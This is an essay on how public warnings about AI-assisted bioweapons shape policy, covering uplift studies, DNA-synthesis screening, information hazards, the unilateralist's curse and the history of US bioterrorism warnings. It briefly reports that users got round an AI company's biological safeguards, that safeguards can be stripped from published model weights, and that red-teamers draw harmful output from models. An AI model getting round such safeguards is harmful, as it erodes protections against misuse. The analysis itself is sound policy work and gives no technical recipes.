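# Public awareness of AI-enabled biological threats as a tool of policy

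## What the warnings are about and how they are meant to change policy

Since about 2022, scientists, AI companies, campaigners, journalists and security services have warned that artificial intelligence could help people make biological weapons. *The New Danger*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Fakti, reports that Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, has said AI could increase the danger from existing or new biological weapons, particularly in the hands of non-state groups. In April 2026 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, issued a statement from London that AI's progress in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for misuse, according to the summary in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

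An AI-enabled biological threat is an attack with a pathogen or toxin that AI makes easier to plan, design or carry out. People who warn about such attacks usually want laws, safeguards or changes in scientific practice. The size of the danger is a separate question from whether the warnings bring about these changes and what damage the warnings might do.

Suppose a biologist notices that a popular chatbot answers questions it ought to refuse. Only the company can fix the chatbot, and only a legislature can require every seller of DNA to check its customers, so she has to decide whom to tell and in how much detail. A private message to the company reaches the people who can fix the fault, though outsiders may never learn whether they did. A newspaper story reaches voters and legislators, but also anyone who might want to exploit the fault. The details that would convince a sceptical official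 are often the same ones that would help an attacker.

### Chatbots, design tools and the steps to a weapon

Warnings often blur two kinds of software. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguished large language models, the technology behind chatbots, from biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. He worried about language models mainly because they could help untrained people do laboratory work. He thought that combining them with design tools could make the worst possible harm more severe and enable many more people to cause it.

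Much of what a chatbot could tell a would-be attacker is already on the internet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the concern that a chatbot lets novices find and understand this scattered material faster than a search engine does, and can help them troubleshoot. It can also supply some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally learn only by working in a laboratory.

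A design tool instead takes a goal from a scientist, such as a protein that sticks to a particular target, and generates candidates. The scientist must then make and test them, since many fail. Accurate claims about what these tools can do, whether reassuring or alarming, can go out of date within a year. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025), an assessment by a committee of American scientists, judged that existing tools could design simple toxins, a danger likely to stay local, and that no tool could design a virus from scratch. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described an experiment in which researchers had used a model to generate the genome of a working virus that infects only bacteria. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reported that, as of September 2026, nobody had published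 a case of AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory.

Access to design tools is also hard to control. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Developers have begun adding chat interfaces to these tools so that users can request designs in ordinary language. There is little research on how much this helps beginners.

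Neither sort of software gives anyone a weapon. Somebody still has to obtain materials, make the agent, test it, produce enough of it and release it. The National Academies judged that AI contributes most to generating ideas and designs, with physical production as the bottleneck, and Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI currently helps much more with digital tasks than with physical ones. A public warning that shows a chatbot giving dangerous advice is therefore evidence about the early steps, but a reader may easily take it as evidence about the whole process. Automated laboratories could ease the production bottleneck, however, and according to one analysis that Chan and colleagues report, experts overstate the importance of hands-on skill.

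### Uplift, dual use and DNA-synthesis screening

Much of the argument depends on uplift, or how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a stated baseline, usually internet search alone. The choice of baseline strongly affects the result. Suppose 10 out of 100 beginners complete a harmless laboratory exercise with a search engine, and 15 out of another 100 complete it when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is five percentage points, which is also a 50% improvement, and headline writers are likely to use the larger figure.

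The choice of task matters too, because writing a plausible plan is much easier to do, and to measure, than carrying out laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the phrase "real uplift" for cases where AI raises a novice's practical skill enough for them to carry out a complex technical task competently. Its pilot study had people attempt a common procedure at a laboratory bench, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet only.

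Organisations use the word "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the British government's AI testing body applies it to how bad actors might use AI to do real harm. OpenAI rarely uses the term, but when it does, it means the change from one version of a model to the next. A legislator who hears about uplift from two witnesses may therefore be hearing about two different quantities, with no sound way to combine them.

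The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a realistic test of whether AI helps people make a biological weapon might breach national security law or the treaty that bans such weapons, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks. Some evaluators then withhold results they consider too sensitive, so the public has to take part of the case on trust.

Biology is also full of dual-use knowledge, which can be used for good or harm. Research on how a disease spreads helps health authorities contain an outbreak, but it might also help someone who wanted to cause one. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that no clear line separates dangerous biological information from the rest, so a simple list of banned topics would not work. The same ambiguity makes misuse harder to spot. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*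 (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for American legislators, the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got round its biological safeguards, but it described them as "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant harm.

The most commonly proposed remedy is DNA-synthesis screening. Laboratories can order custom DNA by sending a file to a seller, who ships them the DNA. Screening means that the seller checks what was ordered and who the customer is. American guidance recommends that sellers verify the legitimacy of anyone who receives a sequence of concern and keep records of the transfer, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* from ASPR, the preparedness arm of the US health department. The guidance also recommends that manufacturers of benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, build in comparable checks.

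Screening appeals to people worried about AI because it happens when a digital design becomes a physical substance, and it works whether or not AI was used in the design. However, the National Academies cautioned that some AI-designed molecules might evade existing checks.

### Four routes from a warning to a safeguard

A warning reduces danger only when someone with the power to act on it does so. The most visible way to bring this about is public pressure, in which voters learn of the danger and press their legislators. In June 2026 a large group of experts and executives tried a version of this with an open letter to legislators. According to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter, the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well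 as leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. Their one specific request was mandatory screening, which the trade publication GEN put in the opening sentence of its *Open Letter* (2026).

Nine days later the consumer technology site SlashGear published *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* (Williams, 2026). People who read only the headline learned about a danger but not about DNA orders. The voters' route seems most likely to fail at this point, because frightened constituents who cannot name the measure they want give a legislator little to act on, and they may well have stopped paying attention by the time of a vote.

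Experts can also go directly to officials, who then write guidance, funding conditions or regulations. This route does not require public alarm, and a closed briefing can include details that a newspaper should not print. But a later government can withdraw these measures. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research. In May 2025 an executive order under a new president directed agencies to revise or replace it, according to a notice on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The White House published its new screening policy on 5 November 2026, eighteen months after the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), a submission from an advocacy group, had warned of such "policy whiplash"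 and urged Congress to put the requirement into law.

Officials also tend to act only after something has alarmed them. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes more than two decades of American screening practice as a series of reactive steps. Some experts would rather agree on the response in advance. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, called for clear triggers for action before a crisis, and the National Academies had earlier proposed an "if-then" strategy, under which officials would start a review when a particular dataset or AI capability appeared. If that worked, policy would depend less on someone raising a new alarm each time.

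Companies can respond faster than governments because they can change their own products without legislation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. But each safeguard protects only the product that has it, and competitors may do less. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), other people can also run their own copy and remove the safeguards. Both problems support Panjabi's argument that voluntary safeguards are not enough.

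The remaining route is voluntary restraint by scientists, who may choose not to do an experiment or to leave parts out when they publish it. Lewis and colleagues advise them to consider possible misuse before starting the work, to ask how much the result would help good actors and how much it would help bad ones, and to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. Academic careers discourage this restraint, because universities seldom count withheld papers towards tenure and funders increasingly require scientists to make their data public. Even widespread restraint may fail, because when many people could release the same finding, the least cautious of them tends to determine whether it gets released. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

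### How a warning can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary for the most obvious worry. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several forms by the way in which the information travels:

- A data hazard lies in specific facts. Someone writes the code to the office bicycle shed on a postcard, and the postman reads it.
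- An idea hazard needs no details. A teacher mentions that pupils once found a way to get free drinks out of the vending machine, and the class works out the rest by Friday.
- An attention hazard arises even when the information is already public. A sign asks people not to use the side gate because its lock is broken. Anyone could have noticed the lock, but until the sign went up nobody had looked.
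- A template hazard comes from an example that others copy. A new employee watches a respected colleague skip the checklist, and soon skips it too.
- A signalling hazard concerns what a message reveals about its sender. An astronomer who takes reports of flying saucers seriously may lose the respect of colleagues, so able people leave the subject alone.
- An evocation hazard depends on the manner of telling. A low hygiene score on a café door puts off a few customers, while a vivid account of the kitchen puts them off lunch altogether.

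For biological warnings, the data hazard is the easiest of these to manage, because the speaker can leave out the technical details, which most officials would not understand anyway. The attention hazard is much harder to manage, because a warning must draw attention to work. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has an enormous number of ways to do harm and must search among them. A public debate about one especially potent method shortens that search, even if every fact in it was already public. He adds that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary who notices the secrecy may infer that the idea is valuable.

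His definition covers only true information, but a warning can also do harm if it is wrong or out of proportion to the threat. If experts announce that disaster is close and nothing happens, listeners may discount the next warning, even if it is accurate. This is a particular risk with AI, where early studies found little or no uplift and some later ones found more. A legislator who remembers the early results, and the alarm that preceded them, could reasonably wonder why the assessment has changed.

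Alarm can also misdirect regulation. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, points out that people can already cause biological harm without AI, and that attention to AI alone may distract from older gaps in oversight. A government might, for example, focus on chatbots while rules on risky laboratory research stay vague. Regulation may also go too far. Anyone can download most biological AI tools, and medical researchers depend on many of the capabilities that worry security experts, so a broad restriction would hinder their work whether or not it stopped an attacker.

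Warnings can also change policy through fear. People tend to object more strongly to a risk that others impose on them, that they cannot control and that might kill many people at once, and a disease made with AI has all three features. Some fear may be warranted, and it can lead a legislature to act when expert memos have not. But it also makes legislators more likely to choose measures that look decisive, even if other measures would work better.

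### Questions to put to each case

These benefits and harms depend so much on the particular disclosure that they cannot be weighed in general. Four questions help to compare disclosures.

Warnings about AI-enabled biological threats differ in who receives them. A briefing for a dozen officials and a front-page story may contain the same facts but carry very different risks. Warnings also differ in what the speaker withheld, and in whether the audience still had enough information to judge the claim and act on it.

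It is harder to say which policies resulted from the warnings, because a law can follow a warning without being a response to it. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Years of warnings preceded that decision, but the lab is also meant to speed up the search for new medicines, which the government might have funded anyway. Stronger evidence that a warning changed policy would be an official citing it as a reason, or a rule that closely matches what the people who gave the warning asked for.

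Evidence about whether a warning has caused harm will nearly always be thin. Someone who took an idea from a news report has every reason to keep quiet about it, and an intelligence agency that found out might do the same. A lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that a warning did no damage.

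## The arguments for silence and for openness

If a public warning caused harm, the harm would rarely become known. People who work on biosecurity, the effort to prevent deliberate and accidental outbreaks, have therefore had to argue about disclosure mostly from general reasoning. Very few of them want complete secrecy or complete openness. They disagree about what to do in the common case where it is unclear whether information is safe to share.

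### The case for caution

One argument for silence is that it leaves open the option of publishing later, while disclosure is irreversible. Lewis and colleagues add that underestimating a hazard could contribute to a catastrophe, while overestimating it usually does less harm, so they treat uncertainty about the danger as a reason for caution. But silence can also do permanent harm. A defence may take ten years to develop, and that time is lost if nobody starts because nobody has heard of the threat.

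Biological weaknesses are also harder to repair than software. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) makes this comparison for newcomers taking an online course. When a researcher reports a flaw in a program, the company can usually write a fix and send it to its users. The human immune system can't be updated this way, and a vaccine may take years. Against some threats there may be no specific defence, so publication could give attackers a long head start.

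This argument is weaker for some warnings about AI, because some of the flaws they expose are in software. A company can retrain a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, and a DNA seller can update its screening program. Bakerlee and Alexanian make a similar exception for published red-teaming of AI models, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a system so that the fault can be fixed. As of March 2024, they considered this work fairly responsible because the results could lead directly to safeguards or influence policy, and because the testers had asked whether AI made known methods easier, not whether it could find new ones. They thought that information about AI's ability to invent new weapons could be hazardous.

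Defenders may not need details of specific threats. Cleaner indoor air, good protective equipment and vaccines that scientists can quickly adapt would help against many diseases, including ones no one has thought of. If a government would buy the same things whatever the threat, a detailed list of threats adds danger without changing the decision. This argument is weaker for narrow measures such as DNA-synthesis screening, because a seller has to know which sequences to look for.

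Another worry is that the people trying to prevent attacks may be the main source of ideas for them. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out in *Bioinfohazards* that researchers probably outnumber would-be bioterrorists and are often better educated or more creative. How much this matters depends on the adversary. According to Lewis and colleagues, a few sophisticated adversaries would probably find the easy ideas by themselves, so sharing those ideas mainly helps defenders. But if there are many unskilled adversaries, most of them might never think of even the ideas that experts find obvious.

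States can also infer from public statements that a weapon is worth having. Lewis and colleagues cite research finding that when Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful, and started its own programme. Decades later, an al-Qaeda leader wrote that his enemies' public worries had drawn the group's attention to such weapons.

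### How much does a few years' delay matter?

A common argument against withholding information is that someone else will publish it sooner or later. Bakerlee and Alexanian answer that this may take a long time. Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, although it seemed obvious to other scientists once they heard it.

A hypothetical weapon design illustrates the value of delay. It accounts for 5% of the total risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If everyone who knows about it stays silent, other people will rediscover it and discuss it widely in exactly ten years, which leaves 20 years of exposure. If someone publishes it today, the world is exposed for all 30 years. If risk is proportional to exposure, publishing today raises the danger from this design by half.

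Bakerlee and Alexanian mistakenly conclude that publication could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. The design's share was 5% of the total, and half of that is 2.5% of the total. If the chance of a catastrophe over the 30 years was 10%, it rises to 10.25%, an increase of a quarter of a percentage point. Publication could add 2.5 percentage points only if the design on its own had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would make it much more dangerous than the one they describe.

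The result also depends heavily on how soon others would find the design. If they would find it in two years, silence leaves 28 years of exposure, and publication adds only two more.

| Time until others find the design | Exposure if everyone stays silent | Exposure if someone publishes today | Increase in risk from the design | Increase in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 50% | 2.5% |
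| 2 years | 28 years | 30 years | about 7% | about 0.36% |

In the second case, a total risk of 10% would rise to about 10.04%, which is about a seventh of the first increase. That could still matter, given how many people a catastrophe might kill, but a modest benefit from publication could outweigh it.

The example leaves out such benefits. Suppose that publication leads, after ten years of work, to a defence that halves the yearly risk. If attackers can use the design immediately, publishing today means ten years at full risk and 20 at half, equivalent to 20 years at full risk. Waiting for rediscovery means ten years at full risk and ten at half, equivalent to 15, so silence is still better. But publishing is better if nobody could build the weapon during the first ten years anyway. The defence would then be ready just as the danger begins, and the remaining 20 years at half risk would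 be equivalent to ten at full risk, compared with 15 for waiting.

A group of scientists had a similar reason for speaking early about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life. In Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, some of them describe publishing a warning with 36 colleagues in December 2024, at least a decade before anyone could build such an organism. The forum post *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* quotes the rationale that the technical barriers would weaken over time, so the discussion had to begin while they were still high. Some of the scientists had spent years working towards the technology, so their colleagues were an obvious audience for the warning.

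Timing therefore does not favor silence or openness in every case. Early disclosure makes most sense when defenders can use the information before attackers can. The argument for it is weaker when a chatbot already gives dangerous advice to anyone who asks, because an attacker could exploit the fault on the day the story appears.

### The unilateralist's curse

Silence also works only if everyone who knows the secret keeps it. Suppose 25 people independently make the same discovery, publishing it would do more harm than good, and each has a 4% chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that all 25 stay silent is 0.96^25, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that someone publishes. If each of N people has a probability p of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

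*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. In the paper's model, nobody is selfish or reckless. Each person estimates an action's value to society, with a random error that is equally likely in either direction, and acts if the estimate is positive. The highest estimate therefore determines whether the action happens, even though the average may be quite accurate. In one version, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful action for a beneficial one, so with four people there is about a 50% chance that at least one will act.

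Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people pool their evidence before deciding, demand stronger reasons for acting when many others could also act, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. Even a little consultation helps a lot. If anyone who wanted to publish had to find one other person among the 25 who independently agreed, the chance of publication would fall from 64% to about 26%. But Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that consultation may itself spread the secret.

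Biologists have acted together at least once. According to Crawford and colleagues, in 1972 a graduate student told other students about a genetic experiment her laboratory might do, and the conversation led to a challenge about risks the laboratory had not fully considered. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and they kept to the pause until safety guidelines were agreed at a conference in February 1975. Bostrom and colleagues use the pause as an example of how to lift the unilateralist's curse, but the microbiologists could organise it only because they were willing to discuss the danger with one another.

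The 64% figure assumes that people err independently, but scientists with the same training may make the same mistake. It also assumes that they act on their own judgement without considering why nobody else has acted. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows that perfectly rational people would consider this. Your decision to publish matters only if everyone else stays silent, and their silence may be a sign that you have missed something. But if everyone reasons this way, you can no longer infer much about what the others think from their silence. The post concludes that such a group would not inevitably publish, but would still make many mistakes and would do much better by holding a majority vote.

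The unilateralist's curse also doesn't show whether a particular disclosure is harmful. If the disclosure would be beneficial, it helps that many people could make it. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American record of the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They suggest that people may remember successful leaks better than harmful ones, but they do not claim that conformity would always have been better. They also describe the reverse problem, in which any one member of a group can block something useful. Letting every adviser veto a warning would therefore suppress too many warnings, for the same reason that letting everyone publish would release too many secrets.

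Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the unilateralist's curse explained why scientists had built a virus from synthetic DNA and published their methods. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) describes what followed as an information hazard, because media coverage spelled out the implications and spread them efficiently. But the article, itself published in an open journal, also uses the episode to argue for better DNA-synthesis screening.

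### What secrecy costs

Advocates of openness reply that secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Lewis and colleagues describe scientists who reported a new variant of a bacterial toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. The scientists withheld its genetic sequence to keep it from attackers, which also limited how many laboratories could study it or work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing antitoxin worked. The secrecy had prolonged a false alarm, and it would have delayed treatment if the danger had been real.

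The forum post *Informational hazards and the cost effectiveness of open* argues that nobody can set priorities among risks that separate groups keep secret, and that people underestimate biological risks because they discuss them less. During an earlier dispute over virus research, the security technologist Bruce Schneier told virologists in *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research* (2012) that a system that depends on secrecy is fragile. If a lock is safe only while nobody knows how it works, and its owner cannot change the mechanism, one leak makes it useless. This is a good reason to build defences that still work after a leak, but it does not show that leaks are harmless when no such defence exists.

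Secrecy also gives power to the people who decide what others may know. The essay *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* describes this problem within effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and is particularly interested in catastrophic risks. It argues that one funder, Open Philanthropy, in effect controlled all the movement's efforts to bring people into biosecurity, and that the funder's staff were especially cautious about information hazards but had little time to explain why. As a result, it says, junior researchers adopted a short list of approved projects without being able to check the reasons for it.

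Silence about these threats makes it harder to recruit people who could help. Crawford and colleagues report that concerns about information hazards ended conversations even when the information was already public. They argue that a talented biology graduate who sees no serious discussion of the largest risks may conclude that nobody is working on them and choose another career. They also suggest that politicians may not fund defences against pathogens if the public does not know about the danger.

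The most important drawback of silence for legislation is that advocates may be unable to explain what they are asking for. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* gives the example of powered respirators, which supply the wearer with filtered air. Buying them for 1% of the world's population at $500 each would cost $40 billion, and they last only about five years. A legislator would want to know what sort of disease could justify the expense and why ordinary masks would not be enough. Advocates who answer that the reasons are too dangerous to share are asking for a great deal of trust. A mentor quoted in the essay says this sort of advocacy had already made others in the field suspicious.

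The essay relies on unnamed colleagues, so it shows that some insiders had these complaints but not how many. Replies to both essays suggest that information hazards only partly explain the secrecy. A grantmaker at another organisation, Effective Giving, answered that much of its opacity came from lack of time, relationships with donors and concern about public relations. Gregory Lewis, replying to Crawford and colleagues, wrote that information hazards were often not the main reason for discretion. Policy ideas need the support of governments, scientists and companies that may have argued for years, and a clumsy public intervention can discredit a good proposal. If these replies are right, organisations could explain more of their reasoning without helping an attacker, but advocates would still have political reasons to approach officials quietly before going to the public.

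### Eleven anonymous experts

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* shows how people in the field divide on these questions. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, consulted more than a dozen biosecurity experts in calls or in writing and published 11 answers about information hazards. The experts were all mid-career or more senior and included government policymakers, grantmakers, and researchers from universities and companies. Some, but not all, belonged to the effective altruism movement. 80,000 Hours offered them anonymity so that they would speak candidly, and published the answers almost a year after the interviews on an undated page. Because it chose people it considered trustworthy and established, the answers show a range of opinion but not how common each opinion is.

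By a rough count, four of the 11 experts argue for more openness (Experts 3, 5, 7 and 9), and Expert 11 would disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary. The other six fall somewhere in between. Expert 1, for example, thinks people underestimate bad actors and must talk about the threats, but without sharing recipes or very specific ideas. Expert 1 would also stop publicising the genomes of new pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

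The experts disagree most directly about what attracts an attacker. Expert 11 compares biological threats to the atomic bomb in the early 1940s, when even the possibility of such a weapon was a closely guarded secret. Expert 5 thinks the danger lies in exciting stories about a lone person who kills a billion people from a garage, and that an honest account of the cost, the delays and the likelihood of getting caught would discourage potential attackers. If Expert 5 is right, the public warnings that get the most attention may also be the most harmful, and including the dull practical obstacles would make them safer and more accurate.

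Expert 9 argues that anyone able to exploit a weakness can probably read the scientific literature, and that anyone who needs the idea explained is unlikely to be able to use it. This conflicts with Lewis and colleagues' concern about large numbers of unskilled adversaries. AI could weaken Expert 9's argument, which assumes that people who learn of an idea may still lack the skill to carry it out. The more a chatbot helps beginners with the later steps, the more useful a new idea might be to them.

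According to Expert 5, the government tells the people who check DNA orders about only some of the sequences it considers dangerous, so they may not recognise an order they should stop. Expert 7 says that a small number of people have gained a great deal of influence by invoking information hazards. Expert 7 has been able to check some of their work in other areas, and says they made too many mistakes to deserve that much trust.

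Several of the experts think that the choice of audience matters as much as the information:

- Expert 3 sees a big difference between sharing something in a small circle and issuing a press release.
- Expert 6 would give facts and details to national security professionals and a more general account to other biosecurity specialists. With the general public it might be necessary not to mention deliberate misuse at all.
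- Expert 9 favours publicising weaknesses that need political action, in a measured tone and with solutions attached, but treats briefing policymakers and scientists differently from writing an opinion article.
- Expert 10 asks whether sharing is necessary to inspire action, whether the listener has the power to act, and whether the listener can be discreet.
- Expert 11 tries to reach particular people and does not think that biosecurity should become a mass movement.

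People disagree less than the arguments about openness suggest, since nearly everyone would accept a detailed briefing for an official who can fix the problem. But Expert 6's approach is awkward for anyone who hopes that voters will press for safeguards, because it might leave the public unaware of the danger.

### Sharing different amounts with different people

Some proposals for AI oversight turn this distinction between audiences into formal rules. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing the general findings of risk models widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI companies' safety policies and gives credit for publishing risk models with the dangerous parts removed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes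 that general details about AI risks can be public without undermining security, especially when someone has already demonstrated the same risks in other systems.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws an analogy with drug companies, which publish how they planned a trial and what side effects they found, but not the instructions for making the drug. An AI company could likewise publish how it tested a model for biological misuse and how often the safeguards failed, without publishing the model's answers. It could let vetted researchers check those answers, or state publicly that it is withholding something and why, and release the material once the danger has passed.

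This would give legislators something better than a request for trust, but someone would have to decide who is trustworthy. Bakerlee and Alexanian warn that this is very hard, and that people who have passed security checks have still betrayed secrets or handled them carelessly. A small group is also more likely to have the problems Expert 7 describes. Admitting outside critics would help find errors but increase the risk of leaks.

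### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Many of the disputes above would shrink considerably if both sides agreed on the facts. For example, the case for keeping a secret would be weaker if everyone knew it would come out in two years rather than ten. Historians could estimate such delays from similar discoveries, although their data would not include discoveries that everyone has kept quiet. Independent reviewers with access to the secret threat assessments could check Expert 7's claim that secrecy hides serious mistakes.

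Whether warnings inspire attackers is also a factual question, but it is much harder to study. Researchers cannot survey would-be bioterrorists or run an experiment that encourages some of them. They have to rely on captured documents, court records and the histories of a few groups, and the next attacker may not resemble those groups.

Other disagreements would remain because people differ in how much weight they give to extreme catastrophes. Bakerlee and Alexanian concentrate on the most extreme ones and acknowledge that many of their colleagues do not. Two people could agree that a publication would speed up the treatment of an ordinary disease and very slightly increase the chance of a disaster that kills billions, and still disagree about whether to publish. More data would give them a clearer picture of the benefit and the risk, but they would still have to decide how to weigh one against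 the other.

They might also disagree about what legislators owe the public. Governments already base laws about spying and nuclear weapons partly on evidence that voters cannot see. One person may see this as a reasonable precedent for rules on AI and biology. Another may object to restricting scientists and companies for reasons they cannot examine or challenge, even if the secret evidence is correct.

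## Bioterrorism warnings before AI

American officials and scientists were warning about biological terrorism long before concerns about chatbots arose, so some effects of those warnings can now be seen. In the late 1990s, the warnings reached a president, a national television audience and at least one terrorist leader. Two later disputes, over influenza research in 2011 and a synthetic virus in 2017, began with scientists' own experiments. Both raised the question of whether anyone could keep a danger quiet once experts had started arguing about it.

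### How the warnings reached President Clinton

In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon and killed 12 people. It had earlier tried to use biological weapons and failed. American senators held hearings on whether their own country could cope with such an attack. *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006), a history that draws on interviews with nine participants, quotes a Senate aide who recalled that "we could hardly get a dime for domestic preparedness". Congress eventually authorised $42.6 million, less than 1% of what it approved for counter-terrorism that year.

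Public warnings intensified in the second half of 1997. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning biologist, put together a special issue of a leading medical journal on biological weapons. In November the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and claimed that the same quantity of a biological agent could kill half the population of Washington. According to Wright, he greatly overestimated the effect and mentioned none of the practical difficulties. His immediate purpose was to prepare the public for the news that American troops would receive a vaccine, in case Iraq attacked them, but viewers could easily conclude that they were in danger themselves. Lederberg, who had done as much as anyone to raise the alarm, later criticised the performance and warned that exaggerating the power of these weapons might inspire terrorists to acquire them.

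That same month Richard Preston published *The Cobra Event*, a thriller in which a scientist attacks New York with an engineered virus. The geneticist Craig Venter recommended it to President Clinton, who read it and began asking officials and members of Congress what they thought. According to a scholar quoted in Time magazine, the novel led Clinton to meet scientists and cabinet members in April 1998 to discuss the threat. He was impressed enough to have the scientists brief senior defence and health officials. His administration later created a national stockpile of medicines for civilians.

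MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) complained that the government was about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars in an exaggerated response to the novel. But the novel probably had less influence than this suggests. A history from the academic publisher ABC-CLIO says Clinton's orders on terrorism and preparedness between 1994 and 2000 were "perhaps" based partly on his reading of it. That cannot be true of the earlier orders, including a 1996 directive on disease surveillance, because the book did not yet exist.

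Clinton gave his own account to two New York Times reporters in January 1999 (*Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*, Public Papers of the Presidents). He named the novel but also listed the Tokyo attack, several bombings and the size of the old Soviet weapons programme, and said he had been asking officials to think about the problem for years. He had found the novel credible partly because of the sources Preston gave, some of which were close to the government. Wright reports that Richard Danzig, a senior Navy official who had long worried about biological attacks, had helped Preston gain access in Washington, and that a former American weapons scientist had advised him. The novel therefore partly repeated warnings that specialists were already giving officials.

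Clinton told the reporters that he wanted to raise awareness among the public and people with influence "without throwing people into an unnecessary panic". Unlike Cohen, he distinguished the risk to any one city from the overall risk. He said that people probably shouldn't worry much about an attack on their own city in the near future, but that it was highly likely that some group would use or threaten to use a chemical or biological weapon within a few years.

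The public heard little from people who doubted the size of the threat. In September 1997 the General Accounting Office, which investigates government programmes for Congress, reported that intelligence agencies still thought terrorists more likely to use bombs than biological materials, which are hard to turn into weapons and have unpredictable effects. It also found that more than 40 federal agencies were working on terrorism without a sound assessment of the threat to guide their spending. The deputy head of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center thought that concentrating on exotic weapons diverted attention from more likely attacks. Wright argues that journalists almost completely ignored this debate. She is a critic of the resulting policy, but the accounting office published its reports at the time, so journalists could have used them.

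### Did the warnings or the anthrax letters move the money?

The warnings do seem to have raised spending before any serious biological attack on Americans. The health department's budget for responding to terrorism was about $7 million in 1996 and $14 million in 1997, though the accounting office considered these estimates uncertain. In January 1999 Clinton said that the government had allocated several hundred million dollars for research. These figures cover different activities, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of growth, and the bombing of two American embassies in 1998 had also made terrorism more urgent. Still, nobody had carried out a deadly biological attack in the meantime, and Clinton justified the money by referring to future threats.

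In June 2001 several research institutes tried a different sort of warning, a tabletop exercise called Dark Winter. Former senior officials played the president and his advisers and talked through an invented crisis step by step, in this case a deliberate outbreak of a contagious disease. They soon ran short of vaccine, argued about who had the authority to restrict travel, and had not contained the outbreak when the exercise ended. Participants described the experience to Congress the following month.

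Nobody can know what Dark Winter would have achieved by itself, because the attacks of 11 September came less than three months later, and the anthrax letters, which killed five people, began a week after that. Vanity Fair's *Unprepared for the Worst* (2001) described the speed of the government's mobilisation as "nothing short of breathtaking". In January 2003 President Bush proposed Project BioShield, a programme to develop and buy drugs and vaccines. Congress supported it almost unanimously and eventually set aside about $5.6 billion for it over ten years. Total civilian biodefence spending rose from hundreds of millions of dollars a year to several billion.

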